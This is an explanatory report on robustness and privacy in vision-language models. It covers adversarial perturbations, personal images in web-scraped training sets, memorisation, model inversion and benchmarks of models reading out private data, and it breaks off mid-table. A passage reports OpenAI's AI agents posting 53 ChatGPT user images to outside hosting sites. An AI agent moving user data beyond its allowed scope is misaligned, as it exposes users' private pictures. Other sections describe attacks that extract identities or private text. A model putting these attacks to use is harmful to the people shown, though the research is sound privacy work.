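# Vision-language models, sensitive data and the trade-off between robustness and performance

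## How vision-language models work, and what "robust" and "sensitive" mean

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and either scores how well the two match or answers in text. Photo search tools use the scoring kind to find a picture that fits a description. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude use the answering kind, which lets a user upload a picture and ask about it. These pictures are often private, such as scans, screenshots or family snapshots. Developers also train these models on images from the web, some of which show identifiable people.

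The models' second weakness is that a change to an image too slight for a person to notice can make them give a wrong answer. Developers can train a model to resist such changes, but this tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary images. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a long-standing trade-off.

Researchers first built a separate network for each task, such as captioning images or answering questions about them, and trained each on a fairly small dataset (Vo, 2026, in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*). This changed when they began training on millions or billions of image-text pairs from the web, and when language models became good enough to generate the text.

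### Models that match images with text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known model of the matching kind, and many later systems reuse its parts. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text. In the most widely used versions, the image encoder cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that update each list using information from the others. The result is one list of numbers for the whole image, called its embedding. The text encoder produces a list of the same length for a caption, so a computer can compare the two.

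Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted the image and text encoders so that their outputs were more similar for the batch's true pairings and less similar for its roughly 1.07 billion false ones.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For an image embedding v and a text embedding t,

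cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides by their lengths, so that only direction counts, and the result lies between −1 and 1. To classify an image, the user writes down the candidate labels, usually as sentences of the form "A photo of a cat". CLIP computes a similarity sᵢ for each label and converts the similarities into probabilities with a function called softmax:

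pᵢ = exp(τ sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τ sⱼ)

The scale factor τ (the "temperature") is learned during training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. The table gives an example with τ = 100, three labels and invented similarities, first for a photograph of a cat and then for the same photograph after a slight change.

| Label | Similarity | Probability | Similarity after the change | Probability after the change |
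|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a cat | 0.28 | 95.3% | 0.26 | 26.9% |
| A photo of a dog | 0.25 | 4.7% | 0.27 | 73.1% |
| A photo of a car | 0.18 | under 0.01% | 0.18 | under 0.01% |

A gap of 0.03 in similarity is enough for near certainty, because the formula multiplies it by 100 and then takes an exponential. For the same reason, two shifts of 0.02 in similarity turn a confident "cat" into a fairly confident "dog". The probabilities cover only the labels on the list, so CLIP would still divide 100% among cat, dog and car if given a photograph of a horse.

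The method was attractive because a user can change the list without retraining the model. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object categories, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples. Training on captions also gave CLIP some ability to recognise printed text and to work out where a photograph was taken, both of which are relevant to privacy.

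### Chat models that read images

CLIP cannot write a sentence. A chat model can, because its builders attach a vision encoder to a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, is about the simplest example. As *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) sets out, it has three parts:

1. A vision encoder, which comes from CLIP, converts the image into lists of numbers, Z.
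2. A projection, in this case a single matrix W, converts those lists into H = W · Z. Each list in H has the same length as the embeddings that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model, called Vicuna, takes H together with the user's question and predicts the answer token by token.

The language model receives a picture as extra tokens alongside the words. LLaVA's encoder cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into patches 14 pixels wide, giving 16 × 16 = 256 patches. Other models connect the vision and language parts differently. *NeoMME* (2026) reviews several designs, including Flamingo, which adds attention layers between the vision and language streams, and BLIP-2, which puts a small network between two frozen models.

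Developers usually reuse an existing encoder. *B-AVIBench* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 open chat models; nine used an encoder from CLIP, and in twelve the developers had frozen the encoder, meaning that they left its weights unchanged. The encoder is also small, with 304 million parameters in LLaVA-1.5 compared with the language model's 7 billion, according to *Robust-LLaVA* (2025). But the language model gets all its information about the image through the encoder, so a weakness in one popular encoder can affect many chat models. A more robust encoder can also protect them. *Robust CLIP* (2024) reports that LLaVA resists an attack on its images once a hardened version of CLIP replaces the original encoder.

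Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that most models still use a pretrained vision encoder. Some recent ones instead train the encoder from scratch together with the language model, or omit it and feed image patches directly into the language model. In the paper's controlled comparison, the model without an encoder did worse at visual understanding, even with the rest of the network enlarged to make up for the missing parameters. Much of the research on robustness concerns CLIP and models built on it, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to the newer designs. Methods that replace the encoder can't be used on a model without a separate one.

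### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the perturbation budget

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered test images. For N test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and a classifier C, *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark paper, defines it as

clean accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[C(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Robust accuracy applies a harsher test. An image counts as correct only if the classifier stays right under every alteration δ that a stated limit allows:

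robust accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε]

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single value in the image, and the perturbation budget ε is the maximum allowed for that change. An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to cause an error. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is always within the budget. If a model labels 760 of 1,000 images correctly, and 400 of those stay correct under the worst permitted change, its clean accuracy is 76% and its robust accuracy is 40%.

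Nobody can test every possible alteration, so researchers run an attack, a program that searches for a change that causes an error, and count the images on which the attack fails. This count gives only an upper bound on the model's robustness, so a weak attack makes a fragile model look strong. This happened often enough that *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark, set out to standardise the test with a fixed ensemble of attacks called AutoAttack. A robust accuracy figure means very little unless it is reported with the attack used and the maximum change allowed.

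The budget is easiest to grasp on one pixel. A colour image normally stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Take a pixel with the values 120, 64 and 200. A budget of 4/255 allows

- red anywhere from 116 to 124,
- green from 60 to 68,
- blue from 196 to 204.

The budget is written as a fraction because many researchers rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, which turns a change of 4 into 4/255, or about 0.016. Others keep the original scale, as *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) does, and write the same budget as 4.

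A shift of 1.6% of the range in one pixel is negligible, but an image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 colour values, and an attack may change all of them at once, each in whichever direction does most damage. The changes can still be hard to see. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) reports that people can hardly tell an ordinary colour image from one with only 16 levels per colour channel. Rounding to 16 evenly spaced levels moves a value by as much as 8, twice the budget in the example, although visibility also depends on the pattern of the changes. Tests on vision-language models commonly use budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

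### Three kinds of robustness

The definition above covers only adversarial perturbations. It describes the worst case, which is the right case to consider when somebody may be trying to fool the model.

Corruptions are changes such as blur, sensor noise, fog and heavy compression that nobody designs to fool the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test for these and kept it separate from worst-case attacks. Testers apply each corruption at several strengths and measure how much performance falls. A model can do well on this test and still have a robust accuracy near zero, because random noise almost never matches the specific pattern that breaks it.

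The remaining kind concerns distribution shift, where the data differ from the training set. The images are unaltered but come from a different source, such as another hospital's scanner or another country's streets. One common test, ImageNet-A, consists of 7,500 real photographs that an older image classifier got wrong and that people label correctly about 90% of the time.

Some attacks fall outside all three. One is the embedded-text attack, in which the model treats writing inside the image as a label or an instruction. For example, a paper label that reads "dog", stuck on a cat, changes a few pixels by far more than any usual perturbation budget allows and leaves the rest unchanged.

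A model can become more robust in one way without becoming more robust in another. *Robust-LLaVA* compares the captions LLaVA writes with the original CLIP encoder to those it writes with FARE, a version of CLIP briefly retrained on images altered to cause errors. It scores them with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions that people wrote. Under attack at strength 4/255, the original encoder scored 3.6 and FARE scored 35.1. But when fog was increased from the mildest setting to the heaviest, the original encoder lost 14% of its score and FARE lost 84%. FARE lost more than the original on 13 of the 15 corruptions tested, and did slightly better only on JPEG compression and elastic distortion.

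That loss varies between encoders, though. A much larger encoder, adversarially trained at large scale, lost 57% under fog, and under one common type of noise it lost less than the original CLIP (28% against 34%). The encoders differ in size and training data as well as in method, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered most.

Results on unaltered but difficult photographs show the same pattern. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) found that versions of CLIP hardened against pixel attacks averaged 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on a set of photographs with misleading written labels, while standard CLIP did better on both. The study focuses on image encoders, so a complete chat model might behave somewhat differently. SigLIP 2, a matching model from Google, performed best, and Jia and colleagues suspect that more varied training data is the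 reason. An older study, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), supports that guess. It found that more diverse data was the only intervention that helped against several natural shifts, and that robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best.

Robustness to one kind of perturbation sometimes carries over to another. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defence that attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial protection against everyday perturbations. It is safest to ask what a "robust" model is robust to, and not to assume that it is robust to anything else.

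### What counts as sensitive information

The most widely used definitions come from European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. *Defeating Cerberus* (Zhang, Akkus and colleagues, 2025), a study of how these models leak private details, starts from the same definition. Because the definition includes identifiable people, a picture without a name counts as personal data if a face, a number plate or a house number lets someone work out who the person is.

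Article 9 of the regulation gives stronger protection to what it calls special categories of personal data:

- data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership;
- genetic data, and biometric data when the purpose is to identify a person uniquely;
- data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

An organisation may not process such data unless a listed exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The boundaries are less clear for pictures than for text. A portrait is personal data, but it becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by specific technical means that allow or confirm identification. A bank card number is in none of the special categories, but exposing it can do harm. Sensitive information in the everyday sense is therefore broader than the legal list, and what counts as sensitive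 depends on the context. Zhang and colleagues argue that safeguards should therefore be flexible. They leave a precise definition outside the scope of their study and test several types of private detail.

Pictures carry more sensitive information than their owners intend. Unlike a written message, a photo includes things its maker didn't choose, because the camera records everything in view. A person who photographs a rash to ask what it is may also capture a prescription label with a name on it, a letter on the table and a child in the mirror who hasn't agreed to be photographed. Screenshots include notifications and open tabs, and a scanned form contains every field, including those irrelevant to the question. A standard vision encoder processes all the image patches it receives, including those that show the background.

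The same sensitivity makes the problem hard to study, because researchers can rarely get many real private documents. Zhang and colleagues had to build substitutes: company emails rendered as scans, tables of invented personal details, and photographs of faces beside made-up addresses and phone numbers. Tests on such material show what a model can extract from a legible page, but are less informative about what it can extract from a photo of a cluttered kitchen.

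### Where people use these models on private pictures

By 2026, vision-language models are in ordinary use. OpenAI added image input to ChatGPT with GPT-4V, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft offer it in their assistants, and any user can now submit a photograph or a page of a document. Vo mentions other uses, including captioning personal photos, inspecting medical scans, document work, robotics and aids for people with disabilities. VizWiz, one of the standard test sets for chat models, consists of questions that blind people asked about pictures. Someone who cannot see a photograph cannot check what else is in it before sending it.

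Offices and archives use the models on paper records. Zhang and colleagues note that governments and newspapers scan old documents to make them searchable. A model that can read a page directly removes the need for a separate text-recognition step. Zhang and colleagues add that many commercial providers have policies against using their models for tasks that involve personal information. Agents are programs that operate a computer on the user's behalf. Many work from screenshots, so anything open on the screen also goes into the model.

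## Personal pictures in training data: how they get in and how they get out

A personal picture can enter a model's training data when someone posts it on a website and a crawler collects it, or when someone uploads it to an AI product whose maker trains on uploads. How much an outsider can later extract depends on what the model retains and how well the company guards the stored files.

Most AI companies don't publish their training data, so researchers learn about scraping mainly from public datasets. The best documented is DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web.

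### From web page to dataset

*DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) sets up a competition in which the training code stays the same and entrants choose the data. They can select from CommonPool, a collection of image-text pairs drawn from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. The text in each pair is the image's alt text, the description that a web page attaches for people who cannot see the picture. Alt text sometimes names the person shown.

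| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Extract image addresses and alt text from web snapshots of 2014–2022, and drop duplicates | about 88 billion |
| Try to download about 40 billion of the images | about 16.8 billion |
| Remove sexually explicit images and obscene or threatening text | about 13.6 billion |
| Remove near-copies of images in the standard test sets | about 13.1 billion |
| Take a random selection | 12.8 billion |

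None of these steps checks for names, identity numbers or bank cards. The main privacy measure is face blurring. A program called SCRFD marks each face it finds with a rectangle, and the download software blurs the area inside. Blurring does not always work, but Gadre and colleagues found that it had little effect on the performance of models trained on the images.

Automatic face detection makes mistakes. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) cites the curators' own test, in which the SCRFD detector found 90.5% of faces, and 75.9% of the things it marked were faces. A commercial detector from Amazon did better, with 93.8% and 86.1%. Missing nearly one face in ten leaves a very large number of faces in a collection of this size.

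The curators of CommonPool publish a table of image addresses, alt text and other data, along with a script that downloads the pictures, rather than the images themselves. Everyone who wants the dataset therefore scrapes the web again. The script blurs faces during the download, but the user can switch this off. The table also includes the face rectangles, which anyone can use to crop out the faces. By the time of Hong and colleagues' study, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times. The curators intended CommonPool for academic research, but its licence does not forbid commercial use.

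People who find their own picture in the CommonPool table can ask for its removal through a search tool on Hugging Face, which hosts the table, but they first have to suspect that the picture is there. Website owners can list the pages that crawlers should leave alone in a file called robots.txt, and Common Crawl follows it. But many sites started to block AI crawlers only in 2023, after CommonPool's last snapshot in 2022. Hong and colleagues found that the download script ignores these site-wide files, although it respects a tag that a site can attach to each image.

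A German nonprofit released the research dataset LAION-5B, CommonPool's predecessor, in 2022. It contains about 5 billion image-text pairs from the same archive as CommonPool, and the two datasets overlap heavily. LAION-5B's creators advised against using it in products without careful checks. The well-known image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen were all trained on parts of it. LAION-5B went offline in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material among the linked images, and its developers released a version without those links in August 2024. In another case, a person found their own medical records in the dataset and asked for them to be removed. One of the creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the dataset contained only links.

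### What the audit of CommonPool found

Because 12.8 billion pictures are too many to look through, Hong and colleagues downloaded the dataset's smallest official version in April 2025, a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, or 0.1% of the whole. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. The researchers used software to extract any text from the remaining images, and a second program to flag possible personal details in that text and in the captions. The second program raised many false alarms, such as random digits that looked like account numbers, so they inspected the flagged images by eye and counted only those they could confirm.

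They found:

- credit cards, some with the holder's full name and security code;
- driving licences, passports and US social security numbers;
- birth certificates, mostly of celebrities but some of children;
- a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition;
- captions that linked a person's full name to their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, many of them from news articles.

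The most careful count is of résumés. A keyword search found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could be downloaded. Removing templates, fakes and illegible pages left 805. The team then searched for each person online and accepted a match only if a public profile or news item shared the name and at least three other details with the résumé, such as a job title or graduation year. They matched 168 résumés to real people in this way. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 for the full dataset, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000 after allowing for sampling error.

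Of these 168 pages, 112 gave a physical address as well as a work history. Others listed a disability, a criminal record check, or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Some included contact details for referees, who may not have known the document was online.

The team ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images. It reported a face in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none. The team checked these by hand and found real human faces in 854; the others were drawings or mistakes. At that rate, the default blurring would miss faces in about 109 million of the 12.8 billion images; the published range is 100 to 119 million. Most of these faces are smaller than 400 pixels, or about 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognise on their own. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name and 155 with a location, and 48 showed a child.

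Image files can also contain personal data that isn't visible in the picture. Cameras store details such as the time, the place and the owner's name in the file, and CommonPool's download script saves them. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags. In a random 5,000 of these, 28.6% included exact coordinates, which suggests roughly 29,000 such images in the sample and tens of millions in the full set.

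Taking a picture down doesn't reliably remove it. Hong and colleagues traced one person's social security number to a military document uploaded from a social media account in that person's name. CommonPool had collected a copy from a different image host, so deleting the original post would have left that copy in place.

These are minimum figures because the text searches covered only English and the résumé count leaves out anyone without a public profile. The rates are low (the 168 confirmed résumés amount to about one pair in 76,000), but the totals are high because the dataset is so large. Its size also makes the problem difficult to fix, since even a filter that catches 99.9% of personal pictures would miss many. It is unclear which commercial models, if any, were trained on CommonPool, but its overlap with LAION-5B makes it likely that some of the same pictures have reached products.

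### Pictures that users send

Chat assistants receive pictures from their users. OpenAI's privacy policy lists uploaded images, audio and video among the personal data the company collects. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reads the policy as allowing training on this material unless the user opts out. In ChatGPT, the setting is called "Improve the model for everyone", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*. OpenAI does not train on data from business accounts or from developers using its programming interface unless an administrator opts in.

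The default therefore depends on the type of account. A scanned contract that an employee uploads through a company account stays out of the training set, but the same scan uploaded from their personal account goes in unless they have opted out.

A picture can also enter training long after its owner posted it for another purpose. In September 2026, parents and children in California and Illinois sued Meta, alleging that it used their Facebook and Instagram photos without permission to train AI models and to develop NameTag, an unreleased face-recognition feature for its smart glasses (PYMNTS, *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition*, 2026). Meta calls the suit meritless. It says it has been open about how it uses people's information and has not decided whether to release the feature.

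People may also look at uploads that are used for training. To teach a model to recognise a kettle, somebody has to outline the kettle in many pictures, and companies often pay contractors to do this. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten described such work at Sama, a company in Nairobi that labelled footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which have a camera and a voice assistant. The journalists interviewed more than 30 Sama employees, as well as former Meta employees, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Meta glasses captured and shared intimate images without users’ consent, lawsuit claims* (2026).

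Workers said they had seen people undressing, leaving the bathroom naked and having sex, as well as bank cards accidentally caught on camera. Meta blurs faces before the footage reaches annotators, but the workers said this sometimes failed. According to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*, a former Meta employee gave poor lighting as one reason. This fits the CommonPool audit, in which the faces the detector missed were on average darker and smaller than those it caught. Both systems depend on automatic detectors, which do worst on dim, cluttered images, and these are common in footage from inside a home.

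The wearers may not have known what they were sharing. The Decoder notes that the assistant needs to process images and sometimes video to work, and that users cannot turn this off. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, thinks some users don't realise the camera is running while they talk to the assistant. A lawyer at the Swedish data protection authority told the newspapers that if Meta is legally responsible for the data, European protections must also cover subcontractors outside Europe.

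Meta first replied in March that humans may review interactions with the assistant. Kanchwala (2026) points out that this reply did not directly address how such footage had reached the annotators. By September, a spokesperson had told the Los Angeles Times that Meta may review data from people who use Meta AI to improve its products, that many other companies do the same, and that it takes steps to filter out identifying information. Meta also points to a light on the glasses that shows when they are recording.

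More than 70 people are suing Meta in a federal court in California, including buyers and users of its glasses and, since an amendment in August, bystanders whom the glasses recorded (Fortune, 2026). One plaintiff says that his glasses recorded without his knowledge after he put them on the bathroom counter, and that images of his family bathing later appeared in his gallery. The plaintiffs' lawyers claim that every activation of the assistant, even an accidental one, sends video and audio to Meta. Meta disputes the allegations, and the court has not yet decided whether they are true. Regulators in Britain and Kenya have opened investigations. Meta has ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 workers received six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people*. Labelling footage still requires someone to look at it.

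Opt-out settings are a weak safeguard for bystanders. Only the owner of the glasses or the account can use the switch in the app, so a visitor or a child who appears in the picture cannot opt out.

### Whether the law allows it

Under the GDPR, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, even if the data are already public. Nobody asked the people in scraped pictures for consent, so developers tend to rely on "legitimate interests", which permits processing unless those people's rights outweigh the developer's interest.

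Hong and colleagues, who include legal scholars, doubt that CommonPool passes this test. The people in the pictures could not have expected this use, as many of the images went online before the current generation of AI systems existed. Legitimate interests is also not sufficient for special categories of data, such as health data. They also reject the argument that blurring makes the dataset anonymous, because many faces remain visible and captions can name a person whose face is blurred.

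American state laws are more permissive. California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information, and Hong and colleagues concede that some of CommonPool would qualify. They argue that most of it would not, because the exemption requires a reasonable basis for believing that the person made the information public, which cannot be judged when crawling billions of images. They also argue that the university researchers who built the dataset may fall outside some of these laws, while a large company that trains a product on it probably does not. These are scholars' arguments, not court rulings, and they call enforcement against academic dataset builders "murky".

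The GDPR also requires organisations to collect only what they need. The DataComp results make it harder for developers to argue that they need as much data as possible, because they show that discarding most of a scraped dataset can produce a better model. Gadre and colleagues trained a CLIP model on a filtered set of 1.4 billion pairs, about a ninth of the pool, and it reached 79.2% on ImageNet. Their best filter improved accuracy by 6.9 percentage points over training on the whole pool. They chose their filters for quality, not privacy, so the experiment doesn't measure how removing personal pictures would affect performance.

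The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, accepted in a December 2024 opinion that legitimate interests can justify AI training, case by case. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The balancing test would remain, developers would be expected to minimise the data they use, and people would have an unconditional right to object. A related change would allow some sensitive data to remain in a training set, provided that the developer had tried to avoid collecting it and removes what it finds, unless removal would take disproportionate effort.

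The proposal becomes law only if both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopt it. Until then the existing test applies. For scraped pictures, the right to object would have the same weakness as CommonPool's removal tool, because people can't object to a use they don't know about.

The Board also stated in its opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Whether it is anonymous depends partly on how likely it is that someone could extract the data from it, so the research on memorisation is legally important.

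### What a trained model retains

Memorisation occurs when a model retains details of single training examples, beyond general patterns. For example, a model that has learned what passports look like in general has also memorised a particular passport if it can supply that passport's number. Researchers have to test the model for this, because finding passports in its training data does not show that it will reproduce them. They also have to rule out that the model made a good guess.

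The clearest cases of memorised pictures come from image generators. Hong and colleagues cite a team that extracted more than a thousand training images from several generators, including Stable Diffusion and Imagen, which were both trained on parts of LAION-5B. In some cases, entering the caption of a training image was enough to produce a near-identical copy.

A vision-language model that answers in text cannot output a picture, but it can leak the name of a person in a photo that someone already has. An attacker can also try to reconstruct a training image they have never seen from the model. The evidence for these two risks differs.

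### Leaking a name

Caldarella, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *The Phantom Menace*, found that vision-language models reveal people's identities even when the developer anonymises the data used to connect the vision encoder to the language model and the data used for fine-tuning afterwards. The names most likely come from the earlier training of the encoder or the language model on captions and text from the web. Most developers reuse these parts, so a hospital or a company could clean its own data thoroughly and still end up with a model that reveals people's names.

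Caldarella and colleagues also found that context had little effect on the leaks, and that simple anonymisation such as blurring was not enough to stop them. Similarly, models that CommonPool's curators trained on blurred faces could still classify people by race and gender much better than chance. The curators suspected that the models had learned from clues outside the face or from faces that the blurring missed.

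A model's ability to name a person is weak evidence of memorisation in the strict sense, because it doesn't reveal which training image the model learned from. Famous people appear often in training data. In the 0.1% sample of CommonPool, Hong and colleagues found about 113,000 pairs that mention a well-known person, with Donald Trump named more than twice as often as anyone else. A model can learn a famous face the way it learns what a giraffe looks like. A high success rate on celebrities would therefore be a poor measure of the risk to someone whose photo appears online once.

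### Recovering what a picture showed

A stricter test has to separate what the model remembers from what anyone could guess. Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri designed one for CLIP-style models in *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2024). It works as follows:

1. Train two models in the same way on separate sets of image-caption pairs, so that a given pair is in the training data of only one of them.
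2. Take the caption of that pair and let each model find the closest matches in a third, public collection of images.
3. List the objects in the matches and compare them with the objects in the original training image.
4. Count how many more of the original's objects turn up for the model that trained on the pair than for the one that did not.

Suppose a photograph captioned "breakfast at home" also shows a guitar, a dog and a wheelchair. Given the caption, a model trained on the photograph and one that was not will both retrieve pictures of tables and cups, because breakfasts usually involve them. If only the first model also retrieves pictures with guitars and wheelchairs, the caption cannot explain the difference, so that model must have retained something about the photograph.

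There was such a difference, and it was still significant for a model trained on 50 million pairs. Randomly altering the captions during training reduced memorisation considerably and had only a moderate effect on the model's usefulness.

The test recovers a list of objects, not an image, and the list doesn't identify anyone. But if the caption contains a name, a wheelchair in somebody's kitchen is health information. The person running the test needs the original captions and a comparison model trained on similar data, which outsiders do not have for a commercial system. The largest training set in the study was an eighth the size of CLIP's and far smaller than CommonPool. A model trained on more pairs may retain less about each one, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

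### Reconstructing a face

An attacker using model inversion tries to produce the picture itself. In the classic demonstration, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) attacked a face-recognition model that took a photo and returned a score for each person it was trained to recognize. Starting with only a person's name, they searched for an image that raised that person's score as far as possible. The resulting faces were blurry, but the most skilled crowd workers used them to pick the right person from a line-up 95% of the time.

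That model was a favourable target because it was trained on only 40 people, with ten photographs of each, and produced a separate score for every person. The reconstruction was closer to an average of what the model had learned about someone than to a copy of any single photograph, so it could reveal what they looked like but not what they were wearing or where they were standing.

*Model Inversion Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen et al., 2025) extended the idea to models that answer in text. These models do not produce a score for each person, so the attack uses the probabilities they assign to each word of an answer. Human judges who compared the reconstructed faces with photographs of the real people recognised most of the faces. The risk is greatest when an organisation fine-tunes a model on pictures of a limited group of people, such as its employees or patients, and then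 shares it. The attacker needs access to the model's internals, which is possible with a downloadable model but normally not with a commercial chat service.

Deleting a picture from a dataset doesn't remove what a trained model has already learned from it. Hong and colleagues cite evidence on language models that removing some personal details before training can make the model memorise others that remain.

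### When stored pictures leak

A company that trains on uploads also has to store them, and stored files can leak without any model reproducing them. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error*, the agents were working in OpenAI's research environment and sent training and evaluation data to outside services. The links were not publicly listed, so a stranger would have needed the exact address to see an image.

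This was a failure of data handling, not memorisation. The agents had access to the stored pictures and passed them on. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can change a trained model, would have made no difference. Restricting what the agents could open and where they could send it might have prevented the leak. OpenAI tightened the security of its research environment in August, after the leak. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes this as the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

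News reports differ on whether the users had agreed to the use of their pictures. The Straits Times writes that they had authorised OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, while Mills writes that they had not opted out. Both descriptions can fit a setting that is on by default, in which case many of the users may never have made a choice.

Constantin reports that before training, OpenAI removes account details and filters out names, contact details and account numbers. But three people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that the anonymised data may still contain personal details. OpenAI would not say whether the 53 images showed real people.

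PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it could not notify the affected users because its technical approach and privacy policy prevent it from linking the images back to them. Hong and colleagues had described this problem for scraped datasets, where a company that doesn't know whose personal pictures it holds cannot tell those people about a breach. Removing the link to the account protects users if someone steals the training data and tries to identify them, but it also means that the owners of the 53 images cannot learn from OpenAI that their pictures leaked. By late September the hosting sites had removed most of the images, and OpenAI was still working to get the rest taken down.

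## What a model can read and infer from a single picture

A model can also reveal private details from a picture that was never in its training data. Someone only has to give the model the picture and ask. The model may read out a visible card number, or infer something the picture doesn't show, such as where its owner lives. Given several pictures, it may also work out that they show the same person and combine the details from each.

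### Reading what is visible

Current chat models read printed text well, so privacy depends on whether they decline to reveal text that is private. *VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four commercial models with 1,000 generated images. Half contain harmful requests written out as text. The other 500 imitate office sticky notes, each with one invented item of personal data: a password, PIN, social security number, date of birth, phone number, email address, credit card number or API key, which programs use to log in to online services.

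Each note came with the same message, in which the user claimed to have written it but said they couldn't read the handwriting. Wang and colleagues counted a disclosure only if the answer contained the complete item. They also collected 50 real screenshots from sources such as emails, forms, ID cards and chats, and 25 of the screenshots contained personal data. They then repeated the privacy tests with a protective system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message.

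| Model | Synthetic notes | Synthetic notes, protective prompt | Real screenshots | Real screenshots, protective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74.4% | 2.2% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 20.4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |

All four models disclosed less on the real screenshots, but 25 images are too few for precise figures. GPT-5.2's rate of 24%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 43.4%, and an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%.

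The oddest result is that the protective prompt made no difference with Gemini on the synthetic sticky notes, yet it stopped every disclosure on the real screenshots and when the researchers typed the same kind of data as plain text. Something about the sticky-note format seems to make the instruction ineffective. A company that tested Gemini on only one kind of image could therefore misjudge the prompt, either dismissing it as useless after testing the notes or missing the failure after testing real screenshots.

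Claude usually disclosed the data and then advised caution. Of its 372 disclosures, 331 ended with a warning. If the scoring software had checked for cautious language first, it would have put Claude's disclosure rate at about 28%. The warning may help a person, but it has no effect when a program passes the whole answer to another program.

The results also varied widely by type of data. GPT-5.2 read out every date of birth and 86% of phone numbers, but only 2% of credit card numbers and 1.4% of social security numbers. Claude read out 89% of the social security numbers. Developers may have trained some models to refuse particular formats without teaching them a general idea of privacy, but Wang and colleagues say they can't determine this from their data.

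Grok's low rate may be partly due to poor reading. In one published example, it left out some digits of a Social Security number, and the scoring counted this response as safe, although part of a number can still help a thief who knows other things about the victim.

These rates measure what a model will read out, not the harm that results. Anyone who sends a clear photo of a card can already see the number, so they gain little from a transcription. The danger is greater when software processes thousands of pictures that nobody looks at, or when an agent copies what it reads into a log, a search query or a message.

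### Asking about a stranger's face

In *PII-VisBench*, Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues (2026) showed 18 open models 200 portraits, which contain no text to read, and asked for 20 kinds of personal detail, from eye colour to home address and passport number. The portraits are divided equally among people with a large online presence, people with a moderate one, people with almost none, and computer-generated faces, for which no true answer exists.

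| Online visibility | Questions refused | Personal data in the remaining answers | Correct in a manual check of 100 |
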